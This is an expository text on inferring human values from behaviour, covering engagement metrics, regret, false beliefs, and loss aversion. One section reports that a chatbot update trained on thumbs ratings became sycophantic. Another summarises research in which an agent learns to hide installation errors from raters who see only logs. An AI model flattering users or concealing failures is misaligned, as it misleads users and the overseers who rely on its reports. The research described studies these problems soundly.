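OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that this update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the mixture of reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because the company made several changes at once, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed on their own.

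OpenAI's pre-release tests and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it had much the same weakness as the new training signal. If people approve of flattery when they receive it, collecting more approval data makes the learner more confident in its mistake.

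The episode also gives a reason to doubt the enrichment–temptation model's assumption that people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. Someone who has just read that their business plan is brilliant may press the thumbs-up with no more reflection than it takes to keep reading. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Feedback collected later should help with bad advice if people have seen the results, but it should help less with flattery they still believe.

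### Surveys

Platforms already have some alternatives to engagement metrics. Cunningham and colleagues summarise a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which surveyed users about individual posts, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. A survey can account for the difference between what catches people's attention and what they endorse. Platforms can also survey a random sample of users, so that the answers don't come mostly from the small group who do most of the clicking.

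But few posts get a survey answer, so the platform trains a model to predict the rest. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4 per cent of the variation. These models often use past engagement as an input, so they may bring back some of the error that the survey was meant to remove. Surveys also add errors of their own, because people may give the answer that sounds respectable, as with the five-star documentaries that Netflix subscribers seldom watched, or the one that favours their own political side.

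### "See less often" as an anchor

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used a button instead of a survey. Twitter let people press "See less often" on a notification about a tweet. The researchers assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value, and used this *anchor* to work out what other behaviour implies. If $B$ is some behaviour, such as replying, then

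$$P(\text{not valued} \mid B) = \frac{P(\text{press} \mid B)}{P(\text{press} \mid \text{not valued},\, B)}.$$

As an invented example, suppose people press the button on 2 per cent of the tweets they don't value. If they press it on 0.2 per cent of the tweets they reply to, then they don't value 10 per cent of those tweets (0.2 divided by 2), and a reply is good evidence of value. If they press it on 1.4 per cent of the tweets they click on, then they don't value 70 per cent of those tweets, and a click would be evidence against value.

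When the researchers fitted a first version of their model to three days of Twitter data, it similarly gave only a 32 per cent chance that a person valued a tweet they had clicked on, below the 50 per cent assumed at the outset. This was because people often open a tweet to find out what it is before dismissing it. In the example, if people press the button on 4 per cent of the unwanted tweets they open, instead of 2 per cent, the share they don't value falls to 35 per cent. When the researchers allowed for this habit, the estimated chance that a person valued a tweet they had clicked on rose to 65 per cent.

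The correction needs an estimate of how often people click on tweets they do not value. The researchers estimated this by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that people valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They warn that an algorithm trained to attract clicks would get more of them for reasons other than value, so this step can reintroduce the error that the correction is meant to remove.

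The anchor can discount clicks made out of curiosity, but it does little to correct for compulsive use. The fitted model gave a 95 per cent chance that someone valued a tweet if they lingered on it for more than 12 seconds, slightly more than if they replied. A person who can't look away from an infuriating thread would therefore usually count as valuing it. Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use controls like the anchor. People who scroll compulsively may be among the least likely to use them. Milli and colleagues considered Twitter's "favorite" button as a positive anchor, but people also pressed it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation.

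### Return visits

In the two-system model of scrolling, session lengths could not separate moreish content from content that people still wanted. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, add the times at which people come back. They assume that moreish content draws people back soon, if at all, while valuable content keeps bringing them back for much longer. With the symbols changed to avoid a clash, their formula for the rate of visits at time $t$ is

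$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t'<t}\left[m_{t'}\, r_1 e^{-r_1(t-t')} + v_{t'}\, r_2 e^{-r_2(t-t')}\right].$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate at which the person would visit anyway, and the sum runs over earlier visits $t'$. On average, each visit leads directly to $m_{t'}$ further visits through moreishness and $v_{t'}$ through value. The effect of moreishness fades at rate $r_1$, and the effect of value fades at a slower rate, $r_2$. If $r_1$ is 2 per day and $r_2$ is 0.1, then after three days only 0.2 per cent of the visits due to moreishness are still to come, compared with 74 per cent of those due to value. A return a week later is therefore good evidence of value.

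Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the timing of visits is enough to estimate both effects. In simulations, recommending by estimated value served users much better than recommending by engagement. They did not test the method on real users.

The method assumes that any lasting effect on behavior reflects value. Agarwal and colleagues state that they do not model long-term addiction, which is a serious gap. In the digital addiction trial, people's habits still affected their use up to six weeks after the bonus ended. A learner that attributed every slow effect to value would count such a habit as a preference, as it would the habit of a smoker who returns to the same shop every day.

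Return visits can expose some content that attracts clicks but disappoints. Facebook once removed several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. Cunningham and colleagues report that this group was more active after a month but less active after two years. But they also find strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back more than chronological ranking does. Users Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day. A learner that relied on return visits would probably have kept Twitter's ranking, and with it the political tweets that readers said they didn't want.

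Some companies already use return visits. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an audio recommender that predicts on how many of the next 60 days a listener will come back to a podcast or playlist. Its designers want people to form lasting listening habits, and they count increased use of the app as success. This may be reasonable for a podcast, but the method has no way to distinguish habits that listeners welcome from ones they would like to break.

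### Regret

Ahmed and colleagues tried to measure regret directly by questioning 21 people, mostly undergraduates, after a total of 1,445 social media sessions over one week. The gap between how long people had meant to stay and how long they felt they had stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. Once the researchers accounted for this gap, length had much less effect. An earlier study of 86,402 sessions of app use likewise found that length did not predict how meaningful or how problematic a session felt. Discounting sessions just because they are long would therefore discount many that people had planned and enjoyed.

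People also regretted sessions more at night and after using a work app. This fits the enrichment–temptation model, in which the harm depends on what else the person could have been doing. The same video may therefore cause regret one evening and not the next. A learner that responded by lowering its estimate of the video would be treating a harm that depends on the situation as a fixed property of the video.

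A platform can use regret ratings to discount sessions that ran past their purpose, but the ratings depend on memory. Someone who regrets a session may misremember having planned a shorter one, which would inflate the link that Ahmed and colleagues found. Few people would keep rating their sessions for long, so a platform would also have to predict regret. Using phone data from before a session began, the researchers could pick the more regretted of two sessions about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding smartwatch data raised this to 74 per cent. Predictions reached a usable standard for only 5 of the 19 people with enough data.

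In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) calculate regret instead of asking people about it. They define the regret of a suggested outing as the utility of the best available activity minus the utility of the suggestion, with travel costs included. Their recommender makes no suggestion if the expected regret of every option is too high. This guards against sending someone across town to a popular restaurant when they would have preferred the café next door. However, the recommender has to estimate the utilities, and if it learns them from past trips, it may learn the person's errors too. When it makes no suggestion, the person may also choose something worse than what it would have suggested. Uğurel and Yabe tested the rule only on simulated travellers.

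### Addictive design in law

Courts and regulators have begun to question whether heavy use shows that people want a product. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages. The case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, was the first of thousands of social media addiction suits to reach trial, according to a 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues. The European Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. New York's SAFE for Kids Act bars platforms from giving under-18s an algorithmic feed without a parent's consent.

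These steps are based on the view that design causes some use, but they don't establish how much of it people would give up on reflection. The Commission's finding is not final, and Allcott and colleagues described the American legal position in June 2026 as unsettled.

One suggested test for whether a feature is addictive would connect the legal question to preferences. Under this test, a feature is addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it when it is there. It is merely engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time on the app. Both kinds of feature lengthen sessions, so a company's usage records don't show which kind a feature is. Letting users switch off autoplay starting the next day would give a court some evidence, although users who don't foresee how much they will scroll might leave it on.

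## False beliefs: a sensible choice given a mistaken picture

People can act on false beliefs about their own future behaviour or about the world. They may leave autoplay on because they wrongly expect to watch only one video, take a medicine that does nothing, or walk to a shop that has closed. These choices make sense given what the person believes, so they need not involve temptation or inner conflict. Most people change course once they learn the truth, so few would dispute that the choices are errors. The difficulty for a value learner is working out what the person believed.

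### A pill that cures nothing

Suppose Erin has a chronic illness and takes a course of pills at a cost of 10 in money and side effects. She believes the pills will cure her with probability 0.9, but they are useless.

If a learner's model includes the fact that the pill is useless and the assumption that Erin knows this, it can explain her purchase only by inferring that she likes the pill itself and values it at more than 10. A helper that acted on this spurious value would keep her supplied with pills and would predict that she would keep taking them after she read the trial results.

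If $V$ is the value she places on a cure, a learner that models her belief infers that $0.9V > 10$, so $V > 11.1$. The learner gives the pill no value of its own, and a helper that used this learner would look for a treatment that works.

But this learner needs to know the 0.9. Suppose it observes Erin at many different prices and finds that she will bear a cost of up to 18. It then knows that her probability times her value is 18, and many pairs fit:

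| Probability Erin gives to a cure | Value of a cure | Is surgery that always works worth a cost of 25? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | No |
| 0.6 | 30 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 90 | Yes |

Seeing Erin buy the pill more times would make the estimate of 18 more precise, but it would not be evidence for one row over another. A helper would need to know which row is correct, because surgery would be a bad choice for Erin if it is the first and an excellent one if it is the third.

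### Separating belief from value

The simplest remedy is to ask Erin how likely the pill is to work, but her answer may be imprecise, or she may exaggerate to defend the purchase. A bet gives her a reason to be accurate. Suppose she can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the pill cures a stranger with the same illness. If she will pay up to 90 cents, her probability is 0.9 and a cure is worth 20.

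The ticket should depend on a stranger's recovery because Erin's own health may change what money is worth to her. If a dollar were twice as useful to her in good health as in bad health, she would pay up to 67 cents for a ticket on her own recovery even if she thought it only 50 per cent likely.

The learner can also look for a choice where Erin's belief is already known. If she accepts her doctor's word that another treatment works half the time, and will bear a cost of up to 10 for it, then a cure is worth 20 to her. She must therefore think the pill has a 0.9 probability of working.

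Erin's behaviour after she learns the truth is also evidence. If she reads that the pill is useless, believes it and stops taking it, the learner can rule out that the pill itself was worth more than 10 to her. It still can't tell how much she values a cure, because she would stop taking a useless pill however much she wanted to be cured. The learner could infer more if she read that the pill works three times in ten. If she would then pay up to 6, a cure is worth 20 to her. If she would still pay up to 18, she might like the pill for its own sake or might not believe the news, and a bet could help the learner tell which.

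### The closed noodle shop

In the restaurant grid, Beth's detour looked like a way of avoiding the doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues then suppose that the noodle shop is closed and the walker may not know it. They represent the walker's beliefs as probabilities over possible states of the town. The walker updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after seeing each shop, and chooses actions according to their expected utility under those beliefs.

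If the walker was fairly sure that the noodle shop was open, the route is most plausible when noodles have a high utility, because the walker would not have headed there otherwise. If the walker did not expect it to be open, the route is equally plausible whatever noodles are worth. A learner that assumes accurate beliefs always assumes the walker did not expect the shop to be open, so it can learn nothing about noodles from the walk, while a learner that allows for false beliefs can discover a preference for something the person never got.

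People made the same inference without prompting. One subject wrote that the man had been heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and "ended up settling for vegetarian cafe". Others explained the route to the second doughnut shop by supposing the walker didn't know the nearer branch was open.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a general formula for inferring a person's goal and beliefs together. The observer starts with a probability for each combination of a goal, a state of the world and an initial belief, and at every step multiplies it by three more:

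$$\underbrace{P(x_t \mid m_{t-1}, G)}_{\text{choice}} \times \underbrace{P(w_t \mid x_t, w_{t-1})}_{\text{result}} \times \underbrace{P(m_t \mid w_t)}_{\text{updated belief}}$$

Here $G$ is the person's goal, and at step $t$, $m_t$ is their belief, $w_t$ is the true state of the world and $x_t$ is their action. Each action depends on the person's goal and belief, while its result depends on the true state of the world. The observer then adds up the results over the states of the world it is unsure about.

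The paper then simplifies the formula by assuming that the person sees the world exactly as it is. The observer can then learn about the world by watching the person, which is useful when the person is well informed. But a learner that did not know whether Erin's pill worked, and assumed that she did, would take her purchases as evidence that it works. Assuming true beliefs can therefore lead a learner either to attribute a value to the person that they don't hold or to form a false belief about the world, depending on what it knew beforehand.

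### Mistaken physics in a lander game

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, inferred false beliefs from real behaviour and then corrected for them. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The beliefs were about how each key press changes the craft's motion.

In the first of the method's two stages, the researchers told people where to land, so only their beliefs had to be inferred. The researchers assumed softmax choice and searched for the version of the physics under which the players' key presses would have been closest to optimal. With only one landing site, a belief that every key leads to that site would explain any behaviour. They therefore used nine sites, with five attempts at each, and required a single set of beliefs to account for the behaviour at all nine.

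In the second stage, the program helped the player without using the goal. At each key press, it worked out where the craft would have gone under the physics the player seemed to assume, then chose the real action that would take it closest to that point.

Players acted as if they underestimated gravity, and the physics that best fit their actions ran more slowly than the real game. The program's help significantly raised their rate of successful landings and lowered their crash rate (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that their *intended* actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement that their actions were carried out rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not statistically significant. This is roughly what one would expect if the program had changed the keys' effects to match what players meant by them.

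The results are weaker evidence that the players held a false belief. Someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly would also play as if the game were slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too demanding. The help also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might benefit any beginner. The distinction matters for choosing how to help, since explaining gravity would not help a player who already understands it. It matters less for a value learner, because the player did not want to crash in either case.

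Reddy and colleagues tested value inference only in simulation. Simulated users moved around a grid of 49 squares with mistaken beliefs about what the keys did. For example, "left" might actually move them down. A standard learner, which assumed the users knew what the keys did, inferred the wrong rewards. When the researchers first inferred the users' beliefs from tasks with known goals, the same learner inferred accurate rewards. A third method, which estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. The tasks with known goals served the same purpose as the treatment with known odds in Erin's case, which was to fix one of the two quantities so that the other could be inferred from behaviour.

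### Fitting a prior and a utility function together

The agency-based treatment handles false beliefs better than temptation. Kosoy's measure ADAM searches over pairs of a utility function and a prior, so it can attribute an error to either one. The colleague who ate doughnuts on baking days had no false belief, so the learner could explain the lapses only by changing the utility function. It can explain Erin's error by changing the prior instead, because she does have a false belief.

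Suppose Erin takes a pill that doesn't work, and she compares pharmacies, times her doses around meals and manages the side effects. If the learner assumes her prior is accurate, none of this counts as skill at being healthy, because someone who never bought the pill would be just as healthy with less effort. If the learner instead chooses a prior under which the pill probably works, all of it counts as skill. The false belief might take 20 bits to describe and restore 300 bits of credit for her skill.

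A utility function that values the pills themselves might also take only 20 extra bits. The false belief is the better explanation when it accounts for more of Erin's behaviour. She has blood tests to see whether the pill is working, would stop taking it if she recovered, and asks about stronger drugs. Someone who simply liked pills would have no reason to do these things, so the utility function would need a further addition to explain each one. The measure should therefore favour the false belief given a long enough record of varied behaviour, but a record of purchases alone would leave the two explanations nearly tied.

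A footnote in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out a limit that more behaviour can't remove. For a policy without randomness, and histories of limited length, expected utility is

$$E_{\zeta\pi}[U] = \sum_{h\ \text{compatible with}\ \pi} \zeta(h)\,U(h),$$

where $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, and $\zeta(h)$ is the weight that the prior gives to the observations in it if the person takes those actions. The prior and the utility function enter only as a product. A learner can double the weight of some histories and halve their utility, with suitable rescaling elsewhere, and every policy keeps its place in the ranking. Kosoy therefore suggests recovering the product, which she calls the utility measure, instead of its two parts.

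For example, let the pill either always cure or never cure, and let a cure be worth 20. In one description, Erin gives probability 0.9 to the world where it works. In another, she thinks the two worlds equally likely but cares nine times as much about everything that happens in the world where the pill works, weighting outcomes there by 1.8 and outcomes in the other by 0.2. Buying the pill is then worth the same in both:

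$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 = 8, \qquad 0.5 \times 1.8 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 8.$$

The two descriptions also predict the same choices in every other situation, including bets. The second Erin pays 90 cents for a ticket on the stranger's cure because a dollar matters nine times as much to her if the pill works. Betting therefore separates belief from value only if a dollar matters equally to her whether or not the pill works. Her behaviour does not establish this assumption, although it is easy to accept and the second utility function takes more bits to describe.

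Whether a helper needs to separate Erin's beliefs from her utilities depends on whose beliefs it uses. Suppose it combines its own estimate, a 30 per cent chance that the pill works, with the utility function it inferred. Buying is then worth −4 under the first description and +4 under the second, so the helper could give the wrong advice. If it instead starts from Erin's beliefs and updates them on trial results that are 21 times as likely if the pill is useless, both descriptions advise against buying. Kosoy's criterion takes this second approach. An aligned AI should maximise the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs, and it does better than the user because it gathers more evidence. This requires only the product of probability and utility, but where evidence is scarce, the AI keeps the user's mistakes.

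The lander simulation suggests that estimating rewards and beliefs together will also be hard in practice. The method that did this performed badly even though the simulated users had simple goals in a small grid.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Developers who train AI systems on human feedback face the same problem when raters misjudge what a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only part of what the system did. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads a log. The agent can run a command that hides error messages, so if the log contains no error, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never attempted it. A rater who seldom suspects a hidden failure will prefer the clean log to one that shows an error. Standard training assumes that raters saw everything, so it will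 then reward the agent for hiding failures.

Lang and colleagues model the rater as choosing by softmax according to the expected value of what they believe happened. Standard training then favours whatever policy looks best to the rater. The paper compares this policy with a truly best policy that looks worse to the rater. It proves that if the same events always produce the same log for the rater to see, the favoured policy must have at least one of two faults. It may lead raters to overestimate its work more than they would overestimate the best policy's, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. Or it may do worse work to stop raters underestimating it, which the paper calls overjustification. For example, an agent overjustifies when it proves that an installation succeeded by filling the log with detail the user doesn't want.

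A learner with an accurate model of raters' beliefs can do better than standard training. In four small simulated cases, this learner found the best policy three times, while standard training never found it. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback was not enough to identify the best policy.

In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, and the feedback implies an average value of 6. Both kinds of success could be worth 6, or an honest success could be worth 0 and one with hidden errors 12. A learner that settled on the second pair of values would keep hiding errors even if it modelled the rater's beliefs perfectly. Lang and colleagues prove that when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, small mistakes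 about raters' beliefs cause only small mistakes about their values.

No one can realistically write down a probability for every sequence of events a rater might imagine. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs by features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball. In an early experiment, raters watching a video sometimes approved because they thought a simulated hand had grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of it. A learner that accounts for what the raters believed can attribute their approval to grasping and train the hand to grasp.

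In this model, a rating is the sum of each feature's value multiplied by how strongly the rater believes the feature to be present. Suppose raters give 4 to a video in which they think the robot grasped the ball and kept it intact. That rating alone doesn't show how much each feature is worth. If they give 1 to another video in which they think the robot grasped the ball but crushed it, then grasping is worth 1 and keeping the ball intact is worth 3. The learner can now use these values to evaluate what really happened in any video, including the ones that the raters misread. The raters' beliefs can be false, but the learner must know them, and they must be varied enough that every real combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations that raters have believed in.

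Lang and Forré have no list of the features people actually use. They suggest adapting a large AI model to supply a set of features rich enough to include them, but their paper is theoretical and they do not test this.

The learner's view may also be incomplete. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that must estimate the hidden state of an interaction, such as a user's intent, with an imperfect model of how that state changes. They assume that raters' preferences correctly reflect the value of what happened, apart from softmax noise. They bound the error in the inferred reward by the sum of three terms. The first shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, the second comes from the learner's mistaken estimates of the hidden state, and the third comes from a correction that keeps the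 calculation stable.

More comparisons do not directly reduce the last two. With the correction that Zolnouri and Cayci choose, these are roughly proportional to the square root of the error in the learner's estimates, so cutting that error to a quarter halves them. This is an upper bound, so the real error could be smaller. The result also requires the hidden state to depend only weakly on its distant past; otherwise the learner's mistakes could build up from step to step.

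### Beliefs that people protect

In the cases so far, a person's beliefs and values have been separate facts, even when a learner couldn't tell them apart. They are harder to separate if Erin believes the pill works partly because she wants it to.

Suppose she starts out 99 per cent sure that the pill works, that each course of a working pill has a nine in ten chance of curing her, and that a cure is worth 20 to her. If she updated by Bayes' rule, she would buy a second course after one failure but give up after two. To still be buying after ten failures, she would have had to start with odds of more than ten billion to one that the pill works. A learner that models her as a Bayesian with a false belief must infer either that she started with absurd confidence or that she likes the pill. She may instead find it comforting to believe that she will get better.

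The two-stage method of the lander experiment could go wrong here because it assumes that beliefs stay the same when the stakes change. Suppose a learner finds that people with a mild rash think an unproven remedy has a 30 per cent chance of working. It then observes someone with a serious illness pay 60 for the same remedy, and infers that a cure is worth at least 200 to them. But if desperation has raised that person's estimate to 90 per cent, the purchase shows only that a cure is worth at least 67.

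One sign of a protected belief is that the person avoids free information. Someone who is merely mistaken has no reason to refuse a free and reliable test of the pill, since the test might save them the cost of 10. If Erin would give up 3 to avoid the test, the belief itself is probably worth something to her. The minimum it could be worth depends on the probability $q$ she gives to the test showing that the pill is useless. If her hope is worth $H$, the test would on average leave her worse off by $q(H - 10)$, so $H$ is at least $10 + 3/q$. Her hope is therefore worth at least 40 if she sincerely puts $q$ at 10 per cent, but the minimum is about 14 if she secretly puts it at 80 per cent. Asking her would not settle which probability she believes, since admitting to 80 per cent would mean giving up some of the hope.

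The reflective standard is also harder to apply. With accurate information, Erin would not buy the pill, which suggests that a helper should tell her the truth. But she might decide, on reflection and before seeing any results, that she would rather not know. A helper that corrected her belief would then save her 10 per course but take away something she valued more.

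## Loss aversion: valuing a thing more because one has it

Someone who would pay $4 for a mug in a shop may refuse $7 for the same mug once they own it. The usual explanation is loss aversion, since selling the mug means losing it. The owner has no false belief about the mug and isn't giving in to temptation. A value learner can detect loss aversion more easily than most biases, but researchers disagree about whether it is an error.

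### Prospect theory's value function

Kahneman and Tversky introduced prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. Standard economic models assign a utility to what a person ends up with. In prospect theory, people value changes from a reference point, which is usually the status quo. For a change of $x$, a common form of the value function is

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

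The exponent is below 1 because each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. The loss-aversion coefficient λ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman estimated it at 2.25 in 1992.

Suppose a mug is worth 4 to anyone, λ is 2 and, for simplicity, the exponent is 1. An owner counts giving up the mug as a loss of 8, and so sells only for more than 8. A buyer counts the mug as a gain of 4, and pays up to 4 if spending the money doesn't also feel like a loss, or up to 2 if it does.

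A noise-based learner might observe equal numbers of owners and buyers responding to a wide range of prices, without knowing who owned a mug. It would estimate the mug's value at 6, halfway between the owners' price of 8 and the buyers' price of 4, and treat the disagreement as randomness. If three quarters of the choices came from owners, it would estimate 7. A helper using the estimate of 6 would buy mugs at 5 for people to whom they are worth 4.

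If the learner's data also include who owned a mug, it can explain both groups by inferring two preferences, 4 for the mug and another 4 for keeping things as they are. If loss aversion is an error, the second preference is spurious, and a helper that acted on it would tend to leave people with whatever they happened to have.

The agency-based treatment gives no reason to reject that value. As with the doughnuts on baking days, a short rule explains many choices. Counting losses double explains why owners refuse to sell mugs, shares and houses. The behaviour is also coherent, since someone who buys only below 4 and sells only above 8 never loses money on a mug.

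An explicit-bias learner includes the reference point in its model. If it sees only owners' choices, it can infer only that the loss-aversion factor λ times the mug's value is 8. If it also sees buyers' choices, it can infer that the value is 4, so λ must be 2. This inference requires owners and buyers to have the same tastes on average, which an experimenter can arrange by handing out the mugs at random.

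But the model doesn't determine whether λ is an error or part of what the person wants. If it is an error, a helper should accept an offer of 6 for the mug, leaving the owner better off by 2. If the loss is as bad as the owner's price implies, the sale leaves the owner worse off by 2.

### Mugs, pens and chocolate

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave Cornell University mugs to half of a class of 44 students and let the other half buy them. If ownership made no difference, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands in each round. Over four rounds, students made four, one, two and two trades. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75. The same students had first traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a fixed sum of money, and had made almost exactly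 the predicted number of trades, so neither confusion about the rules nor the effort of trading explains why they traded so few mugs.

This tendency to value a thing more because one owns it is called the *endowment effect*. Two later experiments added a group of choosers, who didn't own a mug and could take either a mug or cash. Choosers and owners faced the same outcomes, since both would go home with either a mug or money.

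| Median value of a mug | 77 students, no price tag | 117 students, price tag left on |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | $7.12 | $7.00 |
| Choosers | $3.12 | $3.50 |
| Buyers | $2.87 | $2.00 |

Owners wanted at least twice as much as choosers in both experiments, which would correspond to a λ of 2.0 to 2.3. Buyers offered nearly as much as choosers when the mugs had no price tags, so spending money seems not to have felt much like a loss, but the gap between buyers and choosers was larger when the tags were on. A learner that took buyers' offers as the mug's true value might therefore set that value too low, and choosers' valuations are the better guide.

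Kahneman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Knetsch with mugs and chocolate bars. Of the students given a mug, 89 per cent kept it. Of those given chocolate, only 10 per cent swapped it for a mug. Among students who started with neither, 56 per cent chose the mug. With α = 1, a noise-based learner given only the mug owners' choices would infer that a mug is worth 2.1 more than the chocolate, and one given only the chocolate owners' choices would infer that it is worth 2.2 less. From the students who started with neither, the learner would infer that the mug is worth 0.2 more.

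If the learner pooled the two groups of owners, it would find that 47 per cent ended up with a mug, and would correctly infer that people were nearly indifferent between the two objects. The bias mostly cancels out because the experimenters gave each object to a similar number of people. Outside the laboratory the bias would seldom cancel out, since millions of people may start with the same bank or insurance plan.

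### Staying with the same plan

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students hypothetical decisions on subjects such as investments, jobs and car colours. Some students saw a neutral list of options, while others read that one option was already in place. If a share $n$ of students chose an option from the neutral list, on average about $0.17 + 0.83n$ chose it when it was the status quo and $0.83n$ when another option was. Two equally popular options would therefore split 59 to 41 in favour of the status quo.

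Loss aversion is one possible explanation, and it fits another of their questions well. Students said they would accept a rent about 10 per cent higher to move their firm to a better building, but wanted a 22 per cent reduction to move out of it. (Both figures are relative to the better building's rent.)

The formula for the other questions fits a simpler explanation, in which 17 per cent of people stay with the status quo without considering the alternatives and the rest choose as they would from a neutral list. A fixed liking for the status quo fits less well. Under softmax, a liking strong enough to give the status quo a 59 per cent share against one equally popular option would give it only 32 per cent against three, whereas Samuelson and Zeckhauser's estimate is 38.5 per cent. A learner that attributed all status quo bias to loss aversion could therefore misjudge both the cause and the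 size of the bias.

They found similar behaviour in real decisions. At Harvard University, many employees had joined a Blue Cross health plan before several competing plans became available. In 1986, 43 per cent of employees aged 42 to 51 who had enrolled before 1980 were in the Blue Cross plan, compared with 23 per cent of recent enrollees in the same age group. Only about 3 per cent of employees switched plans in a typical year. In a pension scheme for university staff, changes were free and the members surveyed had belonged for 12 years on average. Only 28 per cent of them had ever changed how they divided their contributions between shares and other investments.

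The comparison with new employees helps a learner because newcomers have no existing plan to defend. But long-standing members may have had good reasons to stay, such as keeping a trusted doctor. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version that also let patients choose their doctor, 466 employees moved to it from the standard plan within a year. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggest that the new plan's familiarity helped too. A learner that used newcomers' choices to correct those of older members would risk discounting an attachment to a doctor along with any bias. (Defaults, which take effect when a person does nothing, raise further problems.)

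### What trading experience changes

In 2003 the economist John List reported that the most experienced dealers in a market for sports memorabilia showed no endowment effect, while ordinary collectors were reluctant to trade. If people stop making a choice once they have learned enough, that is some evidence that the choice was a mistake. Such a mistake would fit Kosoy's account of irrationality, in which errors shrink with experience.

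However, experience may make people less uncertain about trading rather than less averse to losses. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, distinguish uncertainty about which object one prefers from uncertainty about the trade itself, such as whether the other party is honest. They suspected that uncertainty about the trade was the main cause of people's reluctance to exchange what they had. People they forced to give up their objects in a series of exchanges later traded as readily as standard theory predicts. If they are right, the reluctance is closer to a false belief about trading than to a dislike of loss, and a learner should look for evidence of what people expect to go wrong.

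Repetition alone doesn't seem to be enough. Kahneman and colleagues saw no improvement over four or five rounds with the same object. But most of their students kept refusing to trade, so they gained little experience of giving things up.

### Whether the loss is real

Kahneman and colleagues regard much of the gap between buying and selling prices as "far from being a mistake", because they think a person's starting position really does affect their preferences. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin developed this idea in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), where a person gets utility from an object and also from gaining or losing it relative to what they expected. In this model a loss really makes the person worse off, so a helper should take it into account.

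Suppose the mug is worth 4 to use, an unexpected gain also brings pleasure equal to its value, and an unexpected loss also brings disappointment equal to three times its value. An owner who expected to keep the mug would lose 4 in use and 12 in disappointment by selling it. Each dollar received brings 1 in use and 1 in pleasure, so the owner needs a price above 8, as before. A dealer who expected to sell the mug would gain 4 in use and 4 in pleasure by keeping it, but would lose 1 in use and 3 in disappointment for each dollar missed. The dealer therefore sells at any price above 2.

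The owner and the dealer have identical preferences, and neither makes a mistake. If expectations set the reference point, that would explain why List's dealers and the students with tokens traded freely, since both expected to part with what they held. It would also mean that an explicit-bias learner that always used ownership as the reference point would be misled. After watching the dealer sell for 3, a learner with λ = 2 would infer that the mug was worth at most 1.5. The evidence that expectations set the reference point is mixed. Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster (2011) found that people were more willing to swap an object when they had expected a lower chance of keeping it, but Ori Heffetz and List (2014) found little such effect.

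The case for calling loss aversion an error rests partly on how people feel after a loss. Deborah Kermer and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, asked people to predict how they would feel after winning or losing a small gamble. People expected losing to affect them more than winning, but those who gambled did not report a larger effect from losing. On this evidence, someone who turns down a good gamble is avoiding pain they mostly wouldn't feel. The stakes were only a few dollars, though, and losing a home or a job could be different.

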